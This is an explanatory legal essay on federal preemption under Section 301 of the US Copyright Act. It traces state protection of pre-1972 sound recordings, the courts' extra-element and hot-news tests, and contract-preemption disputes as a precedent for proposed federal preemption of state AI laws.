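# Section 301 of the US Copyright Act as a precedent for federal preemption of state AI laws

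## What is federal preemption, and who protected sound recordings before 1978?

Federal preemption is the displacement of state law by federal law. Congress and state legislatures often regulate the same conduct, and preemption determines which rule governs. On 1 January 1978, Section 301 of the US Copyright Act displaced most state copyright law, but it left sound recordings made before 15 February 1972 to the states. Courts and Congress then spent four decades working out what the states could do with those recordings. Federal proposals from 2025 and 2026 to displace state laws on artificial intelligence (AI), also with exceptions, raise a similar question about which powers the states would keep and who would set the limits of those powers.

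### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges even when their own state's law conflicts with it. Most preemption disputes are therefore about which state laws Congress meant a particular statute to displace. The Congressional Research Service's primer *Federal Preemption* (2023) sorts the cases by whether Congress stated its intention explicitly.

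In express preemption, Congress states in the statute which state laws it displaces. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for instance, bars state laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier". In 1992 the Supreme Court held that this clause stopped a state from enforcing guidelines on how airlines advertised their fares, because the guidelines referred to fares and would probably affect them. Small differences in wording can change how much state law is preempted. A federal railway statute lets states regulate safety until there is a federal rule "covering" the same subject, and the Court has read that word more narrowly than "related to".

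Conflict preemption needs no such clause. Courts infer it when nobody could obey both laws, as in the Supreme Court's example of a federal law forbidding the sale of avocados with more than 7% oil and a state law forbidding the sale of avocados with less than 8%. They also infer it when people could obey both laws but the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to do. For example, the Court struck down a Massachusetts law that restricted state agencies from buying from companies that did business with Burma, because Congress had imposed milder sanctions and given the President discretion to adjust them. In field preemption, a related doctrine whose standard example is nuclear safety, federal law occupies a whole subject and leaves no room even for state rules that agree with it.

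A statute with an express preemption clause can also preempt state law by implication. A state law that falls outside the clause's wording can still be preempted if it conflicts with the federal statute, so the clause may not cover everything the statute displaces. But courts have also presumed that Congress does not mean to displace the states' traditional powers over health, safety and welfare unless it makes that purpose clear. The Supreme Court has applied this presumption unevenly, and since a 2016 decision lower courts have disagreed about whether it still applies to express clauses.

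Congress also cannot simply order the states to stop legislating. In *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018), the Court held that a preemption clause is valid only if it is best read as giving rights to private parties or restricting them. The airline statute meets this test because it gives airlines a federal right to operate free of certain state controls.

A savings clause, the opposite of a preemption clause, states which state laws or claims a federal statute leaves in force. Section 2 of the copyright statute in force before 1978 was a savings clause providing that nothing in the statute would "annul or limit" an author's right under state law to stop others from copying an unpublished work. The Congressional Research Service notes that the case law on savings clauses is thin and depends heavily on their exact wording.

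A state law can also be invalid when Congress has passed no law on the subject. The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce, and courts have long held that this also limits the states, "even in the absence of congressional regulation", according to Justia's *The Commerce Clause as a Restraint on State Powers*. This limit, called the dormant Commerce Clause, forbids states to discriminate against interstate commerce. It also allows courts to strike down some even-handed laws under a balancing test, as a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog explains. The doctrine has become harder to use. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Narrows Dormant Commerce Clause and Upholds State Animal Welfare Law* (2023) describes how pork producers lost a challenge to a California ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, including pigs raised in other states.

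### The song and the recording

Before 1978, American copyright was divided between state and federal law according to whether a work had been published. State courts recognised common-law copyright, a non-statutory right to control copying, in unpublished works. That right ended on publication, and the author then needed federal copyright, which lasted 28 years and could be renewed once for another 28. An author who published without meeting the federal requirements generally lost protection altogether.

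Recorded music never fitted this arrangement, because a record contains two works. For example, Garry Bonner and Alan Gordon wrote "Happy Together", a 1967 hit for the Turtles. The song's melody and words are the musical work, and the Turtles' recorded performance is a separate work called a sound recording. Another band that records its own version uses Bonner and Gordon's musical work but not the Turtles' sound recording.

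Copyright in a song or a recording is a bundle of separate rights. The reproduction right covers making copies, such as pressing a disc or duplicating a tape. The distribution right covers passing copies to the public by sale, rental or lending. The public performance right lets its owner control or charge for playing the work to the public, for example by radio or streaming. The law can grant one of these rights without the others, and it can treat the song and the recording differently. A pirate who duplicated the Turtles' tape and sold the copies in 1967 reproduced and distributed both the song and the recording. A radio station that played the record performed both, but federal law gave only the songwriters a claim to payment.

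Record companies sought federal copyright protection early on. In 1906 the Victor Talking Machine Company, then the leading label, asked Congress to protect recordings in the copyright revision under way, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Federal Copyright Protection for Pre-1972 Sound Recordings* (2011). Two years later, in *White-Smith v. Apollo*, the Supreme Court held that the perforated paper rolls that drove player pianos were not "copies" of the music, because nobody could read the music from them by eye. The companies dropped their proposal, evidently because the ruling made it hard to argue that copyright should cover sounds that existed only in mechanical form.

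In the Copyright Act of 1909, Congress gave composers a right over mechanical reproductions of their music. It feared that one record company might buy up those rights and monopolise the market, so it added a compulsory licence. Once a composer had allowed one recording, anyone else could record the same music for a fixed fee, initially two cents a copy. The Act did not protect the recordings themselves.

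Between 1925 and 1951 members of Congress introduced more than thirty bills to bring sound recordings under federal copyright, and none passed. Some opponents doubted that a recording was creative enough, or enough of a "writing", for the Constitution to let Congress protect it by copyright. But Barbara Ringer, who later headed the Copyright Office, found in a 1957 study that there was "practically no direct opposition" to protecting recordings against unauthorised duplication. The dispute was mostly about radio, and both sides acted out of economic self-interest.

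Meanwhile, the states protected sound recordings, whether or not the records had gone on sale. Some courts called this right common-law copyright. Others relied on unfair competition, the state law against taking a rival's trade by improper means.

### Two lighting cases and the 1971 amendment

In 1964 two cases about lighting put that state protection in doubt. Stiffel sold a successful pole lamp, a tube of lights that stands upright between floor and ceiling. Sears, Roebuck then sold a nearly identical lamp at a retail price close to Stiffel's wholesale price. A trial court found Stiffel's patents invalid but held Sears liable under Illinois unfair competition law because customers might confuse the lamps. In *Sears, Roebuck & Co. v. Stiffel Co.* the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Federal patent law grants a monopoly only for true inventions and only for a limited time. If Illinois could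 forbid copying a lamp too ordinary to patent, it could protect that lamp forever, while a genuine invention received 17 years at most.

The U.S. Supreme Court reached the same result in the companion case, *Compco Corp. v. Day-Brite Lighting, Inc.* (1964), which involved a ribbed reflector for fluorescent lights. Going beyond the facts of the case, Justice Black wrote that when neither patent nor copyright covers an article, "state law may not forbid others to copy that article". States could still require labels and punish sellers who passed off copies as the original.

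Neither case concerned copyright, but the sentence in *Compco* mentioned it, and people accused of record piracy relied on that sentence. They argued that because federal law did not protect recordings, the states had no power to stop anyone from duplicating them.

The uncertainty was one reason Congress acted. The U.S. Copyright Office recounts that by 1971 a general revision of copyright law had stalled while cheap tape recorders made piracy easy. A House committee put pirate sales at more than $100 million a year, compared with $300 million for legitimate prerecorded tapes. State remedies were limited and applied only within each state's borders. An international conference on a treaty against record piracy was also approaching, and Congress thought a domestic law would help the American position.

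The Sound Recording Amendment of 1971 gave recordings federal copyright for the first time. It mainly protected against duplication of the actual sounds, so musicians could still imitate a recording as closely as they were able. It gave recordings no public performance right, and it had a sunset at the start of 1975, which Congress later repealed. It covered only recordings fixed, meaning first captured on a disc, tape or other medium, from 15 February 1972 onwards. This excluded "Happy Together" and every other pre-1972 recording, and the amendment disclaimed any effect on existing rights in them. The Copyright Office found no discussion in Congress of why the new protection should exclude older recordings.

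### Goldstein v. California

Protection for the older recordings now depended on whether the states had ever had the power to grant it. The U.S. Supreme Court considered this question in *Goldstein v. California* (1973). California had made it a crime to transfer recorded sounds to another record or tape for sale without the consent of the owner of the master. In 1971 it charged Goldstein and his co-defendants with 140 counts of this crime. They pleaded no contest to ten, preserving their constitutional challenge, and the Court upheld the statute by five votes to four.

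According to the judgment, which is reproduced in full by WIPO (the United Nations agency for intellectual property), the defendants bought one copy of a popular record or tape in a shop, duplicated it on blank tapes and sold those in competition with the original. They paid only the retail price of that copy, while a single long-playing record could cost more than $50,000 to produce. They also attached a label disclaiming any connection with the record company or the artists. Because of that label, California could not rely on the power to punish passing off that *Sears* and *Compco* had left to the states, and had to defend a ban on copying itself.

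The defendants first argued that the Constitution lets only Congress grant copyrights, and that California had created a perpetual one even though the Constitution provides for protection "for limited Times". Chief Justice Burger, writing for the majority, rejected both arguments. He reasoned that the Constitution does not make the copyright power exclusive to Congress, and that a state copyright applies only within that state, so other states remain free to allow copying. He read the phrase "for limited Times" as a restriction on Congress, not the states.

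The defendants' harder argument was preemption. They contended that Congress had occupied the whole field of copyright in 1909, and that by leaving recordings off its list of protected works it had decided that anyone might copy them. They added that the old savings clause preserved state rights only in unpublished works, and these records had been sold to the public. Burger replied that in 1909 Congress had regarded records as parts of a machine for playing a composition, and had never considered whether to protect the performances on them. He also found that the savings clause did not stop California, because "publication" was a federal term that did not apply to classes of works outside the federal statute. He distinguished *Sears* and *Compco* because they involved mechanical designs, for which Congress had weighed the encouragement of invention against free competition and meant to leave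 free whatever it left unpatented. Congress had struck no such balance for recordings and had "left the area unattended", so the states could act.

Both dissents attacked this treatment of Congress's silence. Justice Douglas thought that *Sears* and *Compco* had settled the matter in favour of national uniformity, and he quoted the Justice Department's advice to Congress in 1971 that federal copyright was the only sound way to protect recordings. Justice Marshall read the two cases as creating a rule of construction that silence means free competition unless Congress has clearly shown otherwise. He pointed out that Congress had known about record copying for decades and had passed none of the bills put before it.

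Marshall's rule is more predictable than the majority's, and the broad language in *Compco* supports him. But the history fits the majority better, at least on duplication. If Ringer was right that the bills failed because of the dispute over radio, their failure is poor evidence that Congress wanted people to be free to copy records.

*Goldstein* allowed states to punish record piracy "until and unless" Congress took further action on pre-1972 recordings. More states passed anti-piracy laws in response, and the Court's reasoning also extended to civil claims. But the California statute covered only copying for sale, and the decision did not settle whether a state could require radio stations to pay for playing old records. Congress acted in the Copyright Act of 1976, where Section 301 ended most state copyright protection but exempted the pre-1972 recordings.

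## What did Section 301 take from the states, and why did it spare older recordings?

Section 301 ended the division between state and federal copyright that dated from 1790. Federal copyright now covered a work from the moment its author first wrote it down or recorded it, and states could no longer grant an equivalent right. Most of the section's provisions on what the states kept only marked the limits of the federal system, but the one on pre-1972 recordings preserved state rights that the section would otherwise have ended.

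### Why Congress wanted a single system

In its September 1976 report on the bill, the House Judiciary Committee gave four reasons for the change, one of which was national uniformity. The committee cited James Madison's argument in *The Federalist* that authors should not have to enforce their rights state by state, under different laws and in different courts. It thought this argument had grown stronger since 1789 because works by then spread much faster and further.

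The committee next objected to using publication to decide whether state or federal law applied. That test had worked when most works reached the public as printed copies. Broadcasting made it artificial, since millions of people could watch a play on television even though no one had "published" it in the legal sense. Courts had stretched the word's meaning in different ways, and the committee found the results unpredictable and often unfair.

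The old line also let some authors avoid the constitutional rule that copyright lasts only for "limited Times", because common-law copyright in an unpublished work never expired, however widely the owner had shown or performed it. The committee wanted a time limit, partly so that scholars could eventually print old manuscripts. Its last reason was that a single system would help foreign trade in copyrighted works, since no other country had a dual system like the American one. Ringer (1975), in *Second Supplementary Report of the Register of Copyrights on the General Revision*, noted that the United States had inherited the system from England, which gave it up in 1911. She added that nobody had opposed the principle of Section 301 in recent years.

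For almost every kind of work, Congress gave authors federal rights in place of the state rights they lost. A new work had copyright for the author's life plus fifty years, which the committee called "no more than a fair recompense" for the perpetual right. Section 303 gave the same term to existing works still under common-law protection, and guaranteed that their copyright would last at least through 2002, or through 2027 if the owner published them by the end of 2002.

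### The two conditions in subsection (a)

In the U.S. Congress' *Public Law 94-553* (1976), subsection (a) displaces a state right only if two conditions hold. First, the work must be a work of authorship "fixed in a tangible medium of expression" and belong to one of the classes that sections 102 and 103 cover, such as books, music, films and sound recordings. Second, the state right must be "equivalent to any of the exclusive rights within the general scope of copyright", which section 106 lists as the rights to reproduce a work, adapt it, distribute copies, and perform or display it in public. If both conditions hold, subsection (a) applies regardless of when the work was created or whether it has been published.

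Both conditions cover more than federal copyright protects. A state cannot protect a work in a covered class even if the work is too slight or unoriginal for federal copyright, or if its federal copyright has expired. In *Goldstein*, the majority and the dissenters disagreed about what it meant when Congress left something unprotected. For works that meet the subject-matter condition, Section 301 largely adopts Justice Marshall's view that states may not protect what federal copyright leaves free.

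The House of Representatives committee added that preemption is complete even where the federal rights in a work are narrower than its common-law rights had been. This mattered for new recordings because section 114 of the Act denied sound recordings a public performance right, since the committee thought the question needed more study. If a state had then tried to make radio stations pay the owner of a 1975 recording, subsection (a) would, on the committee's reading, have displaced the state right even though federal law put nothing in its place. The recording is fixed and belongs to a covered class, and section 106 lists public performance.

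The committee also refused to make exceptions for particular trades. Printers asked to keep common-law protection for the advertising layouts they drew up for customers, which competitors often copied. They did not want the expense of registering each layout and suing in federal court. The committee replied that these were procedural problems and did not justify an exemption.

The committee said it had tried to state the principle in "the clearest and most unequivocal language possible", to prevent "vague borderline areas" between state and federal protection. The subject-matter condition comes fairly close to that standard, since people can usually tell whether someone has written a work down or recorded it. But the Act never defines "equivalent", and deciding whether two legal rights are equivalent takes judgement. At a Berkeley symposium in April 2026, the law professor Guy Rub recalled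 the committee's promise of clarity while discussing decades of litigation over contracts, according to Tushnet's notes in *Copyright Act Panel 4*.

### What remained outside the federal system

Subsection (b), a savings clause, provides that nothing in the Act "annuls or limits" state rights in three situations. Clause (1) covers subject matter outside sections 102 and 103, including unfixed works. Clause (2) covers claims over conduct that began before 1 January 1978, so the new law did not end existing disputes. Clause (3) covers activities that violate rights not equivalent to copyright.

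The committee described subsection (b) as "the obverse of subsection (a)", and clauses (1) and (3) repeat subsection (a)'s two conditions in the negative. A state claim that fails either condition would survive subsection (a) even without these clauses, but they make it harder to argue that the Act displaces such claims by implication.

Section 301 does not preempt state protection for unfixed works. Suppose a pianist improvises a piece in a club in 1980 and neither records it nor writes it down. A rival hears it, remembers the tune and performs it the following week. The improvisation is a work of authorship, but nobody has fixed it, so the subject-matter condition fails and clause (1) preserves any claim she has under her state's common law. If she later records the piece, federal copyright covers it from then on, and she can no longer use state common-law copyright against new copying.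 The committee's examples of unfixed works included a speech made without notes and a dance that nobody had filmed or notated.

The same facts can also produce one claim that survives and another that does not. Suppose a visitor takes a composer's only manuscript from her desk and prints a thousand copies. The music is fixed on paper, so it meets the subject-matter condition. A state claim over the printing would enforce a right against reproduction, which is the right section 106 grants. Subsection (a) displaces that claim, and the composer has to sue for copyright infringement in federal court. But she can also sue for conversion, the state-law wrong of taking or keeping someone else's property, because the visitor took her manuscript. She would have that claim even if he had printed nothing. The committee wrote that Section 301 leaves such claims alone, and clause (3) preserves them.

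Residual state claims of this kind have no expiry date, and they can involve works that federal copyright fully covers. The House of Representatives committee expected privacy, trade secrets, defamation and fraud claims to survive as long as they contained elements "different in kind from copyright infringement". It also expected contracts to remain enforceable, but was less sure about interference with contract, where a third party disrupts an agreement between others. The committee thought the Act would displace such a claim if it was merely equivalent to copyright protection. A claim's name therefore could not determine whether it survived. The Senate's bill had listed examples in clause (3) itself, but the House deleted them, so courts had to interpret the word "equivalent" without them.

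### How the older recordings became an exception

Neither limit would have saved state laws against record piracy from preemption. A sound recording is a fixed work in a class that section 102 covers, and a law against duplicating it enforces a right of reproduction. In early 1975 the revision bill contained no exception for recordings, so on its face it would have ended the state protection that *Goldstein* had upheld two years before.

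On 8 May 1975, Irwin Goldbloom, a Deputy Assistant Attorney General in the Justice Department, told a House subcommittee that the draft "could be read as abrogating" the laws of 29 states against piracy of pre-1972 recordings. He predicted an "immediate resurgence of piracy" and proposed a new clause exempting "sound recordings fixed prior to February 15, 1972". According to the U.S. Copyright Office, the Recording Industry Association of America, which represents the record companies, strongly supported him.

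The Senate Judiciary Committee put Goldbloom's clause into its bill in November 1975. In her analysis of the change, Ringer reported that the committee had counted 32 states that prohibited record piracy by statute and four more that did so under common law. She agreed that Congress should not put the old recordings into the public domain immediately, but she objected that the Senate's clause had no end date. State protection generally had none either, so a record from 1920 could stay protected forever, while federal copyright in a recording from 1973 would eventually expire. The clause would have kept perpetual protection for older recordings while Congress was abolishing it for other works.

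Ringer suggested ending the exemption for older recordings on 15 February 2047, 75 years after federal copyright first covered new recordings. Seventy-five years was also the Act's longest total term for works already under federal copyright. She conceded to the subcommittee that the date might seem distant, but asked its members to compare it with "eternity". The House committee adopted the date.

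Before the House acted, the Department of Justice sought to narrow its own wording. In its *Letter to Hon. Robert Kastenmeier* (1976), it told the subcommittee's chairman on 27 July that it had only recently recognised the "undue scope" of the clause. Goldbloom had wanted to save the states' piracy laws, but the clause exempted every state law on the old recordings. The Department proposed to save only state rights equivalent to those that section 114 gave newer recordings. Section 114 included no right of public performance, so this limit would apparently have stopped the states from creating or keeping one for older recordings.

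Congress did not adopt the narrower wording. The House followed the letter's advice on clause (3) and struck out the list of examples, so it seems unlikely that the drafters missed the letter. But the committee's explanation of the exception mentions only the Department's original testimony and gives no reason for keeping the broader language. *The Conference Report on the Copyright Act of 1976* (U.S. Congress, 1976) shows that House and Senate negotiators then settled on the House version. The exception became subsection (c), which was to protect "any rights or remedies under the common law or statutes of any State" in pre-1972 recordings until 2047.

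### The exception at work

Suppose that in 1980 a pirate duplicated the Turtles' 1967 recording of "Happy Together" and sold the tapes in California. A state claim against him would have met both conditions in subsection (a), so without an exception federal law would have displaced it. Clauses (1) and (3) of subsection (b) would not have applied, because the recording was fixed and the right was equivalent to copyright. Subsection (c) would have preserved the claim only because the Turtles made the recording before 15 February 1972. If they had made it a week after that date, its owner would have had to rely on federal copyright.

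If the piracy instead began in March 2047, the state claim would fail under the text as Congress enacted it, because subsection (a) applies to conduct that begins on or after 15 February 2047. No federal claim would replace it, because the last sentence of subsection (c) denied the old recordings federal copyright "before, on, or after" that date. Anyone could then copy the recording, but a pirate who had started in January 2047 would still have to answer under state law.

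Subsection (c) allowed state protection to last until the sunset date but did not require it to. It preserved whatever rights a state chose to give, and a state could give fewer rights or end them sooner. A recording's date showed exactly whether the states still governed it, and this was probably the clearest line in Section 301. But the Act left each state's law to determine what rights owners had in those recordings, including whether they could charge a radio station for playing them.

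Congress moved the sunset in 1998, when it lengthened copyright terms generally by twenty years. It substituted "2067" for "2047" wherever the date appeared, according to the amendment notes in Counsel Stack's *Preemption with respect to other laws*. The U.S. Copyright Office compares a song published in 1922, which entered the public domain at the end of 1997, with a recording of the same song from the same year. Under the amended text, state law could protect the recording until 2067, about 145 years after the musicians made it. That remained the rule until Congress replaced subsection (c) in 2018.

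### Why the old recordings did not get federal copyright

Congress could have treated old recordings like other works under common-law protection, replacing the state right with a federal one. The early revision bills left it unclear whether existing recordings would qualify for federal copyright, and in 1967 record industry witnesses urged the Senate to include them expressly. Two years later Senator Harrison Williams offered an amendment that would have done so, although its main purpose was to create a performance right. The performance right stayed in the Senate's bill until 1974, but a subcommittee dropped the part about existing recordings. The U.S. Copyright Office reviewed the legislative history in 2011 and found that the subcommittee's report gave no explanation.

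The Office found no stated reason in the 1976 documents either, and it described two theories. One, from the treatise *Nimmer on Copyright*, is that the exception was a mistake. On this view, the Justice Department and the Senate overlooked that the bill, as it then stood, already gave federal protection to all sound recordings. Piracy would not have returned, because federal copyright would have taken over when the bill preempted the state laws. If so, the industry association and the Copyright Office made the same mistake, since both read the bill as the Justice Department did.

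The final text makes it hard to attribute the exception to oversight alone. Section 303 gave federal copyright to existing works that were neither copyrighted nor in the public domain, and a court might have found that it covered old recordings. The last sentence of subsection (c) prevents that. It begins "Notwithstanding the provisions of section 303" and denies federal copyright to every pre-1972 recording, so its drafters evidently saw that section 303 might otherwise apply. A misreading may explain why the Senate added the exception, but not why the House went further and ruled out federal copyright altogether.

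The other theory is that Congress acted out of habit. When it extended copyright to a new kind of work, it usually covered only future examples, as it did with musical compositions in 1831 and photographs in 1865. This theory fits the 1971 amendment well but not the 1976 Act, because section 303 brought in nearly every other existing work that state law had protected. According to Tushnet's notes from the 2026 symposium, the legal scholar Anthony Reese attributed the omission to a larger "lack of certainty about the topic". That is plausible given how long Congress had argued over recordings, but it leaves unclear what the legislators were uncertain about.

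The documents show that Congress saved the state laws because it feared a return of piracy, and added the sunset because it disliked perpetual protection. Federal copyright for a fixed term would have met both concerns and given the old recordings the national uniformity that the House committee wanted for everything else.

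## How have courts decided which state claims are equivalent to copyright?

Because Section 301 does not define "equivalent", judges have decided case by case which state claims it preempts. Subsection (c) exempted claims over pre-1972 recordings, but for other fixed works, judges still disagree after nearly fifty years about whether Section 301 preempts contract claims. That disagreement now matters to AI companies because website owners have begun to sue them under state law for copying text to train their models.

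### The extra-element test

Most courts use the extra-element test, under which a state claim survives if it requires proof of something that makes it different in kind from copyright infringement. The Act does not contain this test. Winter (1997), writing for the Second Circuit in *NBA v. Motorola, Inc.*, took it from the court's earlier decision in *Computer Associates v. Altai* (1992), which had taken it from the treatise *Nimmer on Copyright*. The Second Circuit is the federal appeals court whose region includes New York. Each regional appeals court binds the federal trial courts beneath it, and two appeals courts can disagree until the Supreme Court settles the point.

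A court first checks that the work is a kind that copyright covers. It then lists what the plaintiff must prove under state law and sets aside any act that would infringe copyright, such as reproducing, distributing or performing the work. If nothing is left, Section 301 preempts the claim. Otherwise, the court asks whether what remains changes the nature of the claim or only its scope. Under *Altai*, a requirement that the defendant acted knowingly changes only the scope, because the wrong is still copying.

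Suppose a research firm writes a report on copper mines for one client, who promises to keep it secret and not copy it. The client copies the text and sells the copies to the firm's competitors. The firm sues for misappropriation, theft of trade secrets and breach of contract.

Misappropriation, in its broad form, forbids a business from profiting unfairly from another's labour. The firm would have to prove that it paid for the research and that the client copied and sold the result. Copying and selling are reproduction and distribution, and calling them unfair adds no further element, so Section 301 preempts the claim. For a trade-secret claim, the firm must show that the contents were secret and that the client broke a confidence by disclosing them. Neither element is part of copyright infringement, and Winter noted that such claims generally survive.

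The contract claim is harder to classify. The firm must prove that the client promised not to copy and broke that promise. Infringement requires no promise, and most appeals courts have treated that difference as enough to avoid preemption. But the client promised only to refrain from something that copyright law already forbids, so the Second Circuit would probably hold that the claim is equivalent to copyright.

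### The list that Congress deleted

All three kinds of claim were on the list of examples that the House removed from clause (3) in 1976. According to Tushnet's notes from the 2026 Berkeley symposium, the law professor Shyamkrishna Balganesh traced the deletion to a dispute over misappropriation. In a 1965 report, the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, called misappropriation "the virtual equivalent" of copyright and left it off the proposed list, which included contract. A Patent and Trademark Office official, representing the Commerce Department, later argued for adding it so that judges could respond to new kinds of unfair copying. The Justice Department firmly opposed this, arguing that it would defeat the logic of preemption. Balganesh thought the Department had misrepresented the doctrine as vague and a threat to competition. Tushnet added in brackets that she did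 not see a misrepresentation.

Congress dropped contract and trade secrets from the Act's text along with misappropriation. The House committee's report, evidently written for the earlier text, still explained "the examples in clause (3)". The committee wrote that misappropriation was "not necessarily synonymous with copyright infringement" and that states should be able to stop a competitor from persistently taking "hot" news. It also wanted states to remain free to punish a stranger who broke through a computer database's security and took the data, according to the text that Counsel Stack reproduces.

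The statute therefore contained no list of examples, although the committee report described one. A judge could infer that Congress had rejected the examples, or that it thought the general words of clause (3) already covered them. The history does not clearly support either reading. The objections Balganesh described were to misappropriation, but the House also deleted contract, which had been on the proposed list since 1965. Courts might face a similar task in interpreting "generally applicable" in some of the AI bills.

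### Hot news and the narrowing of misappropriation

The hot-news claim comes from *International News Service v. Associated Press*, a 1918 Supreme Court case. Both companies sold news to newspapers. International News Service took facts from Associated Press bulletins and from Associated Press stories printed in East Coast papers, then wired them to its own customers, including West Coast papers that had not yet gone to press. Copyright does not protect facts, but the Court held that taking them this way was misappropriation. The decision lost its force as federal law in 1938, when the Court largely abandoned federal common law, but some states had adopted the idea. New York's courts extended it to "any form of commercial immorality".

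The National Basketball Association (NBA) relied on New York's misappropriation law when it sued over SportsTrax, a Motorola pager that showed the scores of games in progress. Motorola's partner STATS employed reporters who followed the games on television or radio and typed in the scores, which reached the pager two or three minutes later. The trial judge found misappropriation and prohibited the service. She reasoned that Section 301 did not preempt the claim because a basketball game is not a work of authorship.

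The Second Circuit reversed in 1997. The reporters had taken the scores from broadcasts. Copyright covers a recorded broadcast, but federal law lets anyone use the facts in it. If those facts fell outside the subject-matter condition, a state could give the NBA exclusive rights in material that Congress had left to the public. Winter therefore held that the condition covers uncopyrightable material inside a copyrightable work. He also held that "commercial immorality" was practically another name for wrongful copying, so Section 301 displaced most of New York's doctrine.

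A narrow hot-news claim survived preemption. The plaintiff must have gathered information at some cost, and the information must lose its value quickly. The defendant must compete directly with the plaintiff and free-ride on its effort, in a way that threatens to make the product not worth producing. Winter treated the time-sensitivity, the free-riding and the threat to the product as the extra elements. The NBA could not prove free-riding because STATS paid to collect its own scores. The result might have been different if STATS had copied the scores from the NBA's planned rival pager service.

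Winter relied partly on the House committee's passage about hot news to explain why any hot-news claim survived preemption. He quoted clause (3) as enacted but did not mention that the House had removed the list the committee was describing. Balganesh criticised appeals courts of the 1980s and 1990s for reviving the doctrine based on a report that did not match the Act. His criticism weakens the court's account of what Congress intended more than it weakens the result, because clause (3) still saves any claim not equivalent to copyright, and free-riding that would put a news service out of business is arguably more than copying.

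The same court made the exception harder to use in 2011. Barclays, Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year on research into public companies. They sent clients recommendations to buy or sell shares, usually before the stock market opened, and earned commissions when the clients traded. A news service, Theflyonthewall.com (Fly), collected the recommendations from chat rooms, other media and market contacts, and sold them to subscribers as one-line headlines. The banks won a copyright claim over passages that Fly had copied from 17 reports, and Fly did not appeal that part of the judgment. The trial judge also found Fly liable for hot-news misappropriation and ordered it to delay the headlines by between thirty minutes and several hours.

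Sack (2011), in *Barclays Capital Inc. v. Theflyonthewall.com, Inc.*, reversed the misappropriation ruling. He wrote that unfairness alone could not save a claim from preemption, since copyright already provides a remedy for wrongful copying, and that new technology commonly destroys business models. He was also concerned about uniformity, because a broad exception could make the same headline unlawful in New York but lawful in Florida, where no authority showed whether hot-news claims were recognised. Cahill's *Second Circuit Holds Financial Firms' Claim for "Hot News" Misappropriation Preempted* (2011) highlighted the distinction between making news and breaking it. The banks made news by issuing recommendations that moved share prices, but this gave them no right to control who reported it.

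Google and Twitter had urged the court to abolish hot-news claims. Sack answered that his panel was bound by the NBA decision. Balganesh credits the 2011 ruling with correcting the mistake about legislative history, although courts elsewhere, including in Ohio, had adopted the doctrine by then. That credit seems generous, because Sack still attributed the exception to Congress.

### Whether a promise is enough

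In a footnote, Sack observed that the banks could presumably enforce the terms they imposed on their own clients even without a hot-news claim. He cited *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the best-known decision on contracts under Section 301. ProCD sold a database of telephone listings under a licence that prohibited commercial use, and it sued a customer who put the listings into a commercial product. According to Perkins Coie's *Does Copyright Law Preempt Contractual Provisions Imposing AI-Related Usage Restrictions on Content?*, the trial court held the contract claim preempted, but the Seventh Circuit reversed on appeal.

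Judge Easterbrook reasoned that copyright is "a right against the world", while a contract generally binds only the people who made it. Someone who found ProCD's disc in the street would not have agreed to the contract and could copy the listings freely. On this view, a business can use a contract to protect the same facts that a state may not protect through a general misappropriation law.

Rub (2023) reports in *Copyright and Copying Rights* that courts had ruled on contract preemption under the Act in more than 350 decisions. The Fifth, Eleventh and Federal Circuits share Easterbrook's view, and the Fourth, Eighth and Ninth come close to it. For years the Sixth Circuit, which hears few copyright cases, was the only appeals court to disagree.

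The Second Circuit joined the minority in *Universal Instruments v. Micro Systems Engineering* (2019). A software company claimed that a customer had breached their contract by adapting the company's code. The court held in a few paragraphs that Section 301 displaced the contract claim, because the company was using it only to enforce the exclusive right of adaptation.

The Second Circuit applied the same reasoning to a website in *ML Genius Holdings v. Google* (2022). Genius published song lyrics with the copyright owners' permission, and its terms of service prohibited visitors from copying the content commercially. It alleged that Google had copied lyrics from the site and displayed them in search results, so that people no longer needed to visit Genius. Google also had the copyright owners' permission to show the lyrics. The court held that the right Genius asserted was "coextensive"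 with a copyright owner's control over reproduction and derivative use. Google's alleged promise did not prevent preemption, because it covered only acts that section 106 already reserves to copyright owners.

The Genius case shows a weakness in Easterbrook's distinction between contracts and property rights. Genius's terms purported to bind anyone who used the site, without a signature or even a click, an arrangement known as browsewrap. Such a contract would bind almost as many people as a property right does. Genius also did not own copyright in the lyrics, so its contract claim would have let it control the copying of words that belonged to others.

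Rub nevertheless thinks the Second Circuit is wrong. Section 301 displaces rights "equivalent" to copyright's exclusive rights, and he objects that the court asked only whether the contract restricted an act that copyright also covers. Unlike copyright, a contract requires assent and something given in exchange, it does not bind third parties, and its remedies are usually weaker. Rub also finds no sign that Congress wanted to end the states' role in regulating copying altogether, rather than just common-law copyright. Websites that publish sports results, weather reports or users' reviews often own no copyright in them and rely on contracts to stop competitors from copying them in bulk.

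In 2023 the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Supreme Court, agreed that the Second Circuit's approach swept "too broadly" but advised the Court not to hear Genius's appeal because browsewrap raised separate difficulties. The Court declined the case that June. By then appeals courts had held only three contracts preempted since the Act passed, two of them in the Second Circuit. Trial courts there have extended the approach, for instance to a software licence that prohibited reverse engineering. Perkins Coie warns that the approach could also defeat terms that forbid using a website's content to train AI. A site that hosts other people's posts would be particularly vulnerable, since it might lose its contract claim and have no copyright claim to replace it.

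The Supreme Court has never interpreted Section 301's preemption clause, and questions about it can stay open for decades. California enacted its Resale Royalty Act in 1976, the same year Congress enacted Section 301. The state law entitled artists to five per cent of the price whenever someone resold their work in California. Federal copyright law lets the owner of a painting resell it without paying the artist. In *Close v. Sotheby's* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 301 displaced the state law because it altered the artist's right to control distribution. Claims over resales before 1978 survived because clause (2) protects them. From 1978 until that ruling, artists and dealers had no definitive answer about whether Section 301 displaced the royalty.

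### Conflict preemption as an alternative

Rub does not think every contract over copied material should be enforceable. At the 2026 symposium he suggested that Section 301(a) "might ask the wrong question" and that courts should rely more on conflict preemption, which depends on how a claim affects the purposes of copyright law rather than on its formal elements. Tushnet's notes record two main questions: what interest the state claim promotes, and whether enforcing it would harm the copyright system. A claim that protects privacy would be less likely to be preempted than one that promotes creativity or the sale of information. A judge could also consider whether the parties negotiated the contract individually and how much market power the stronger party had.

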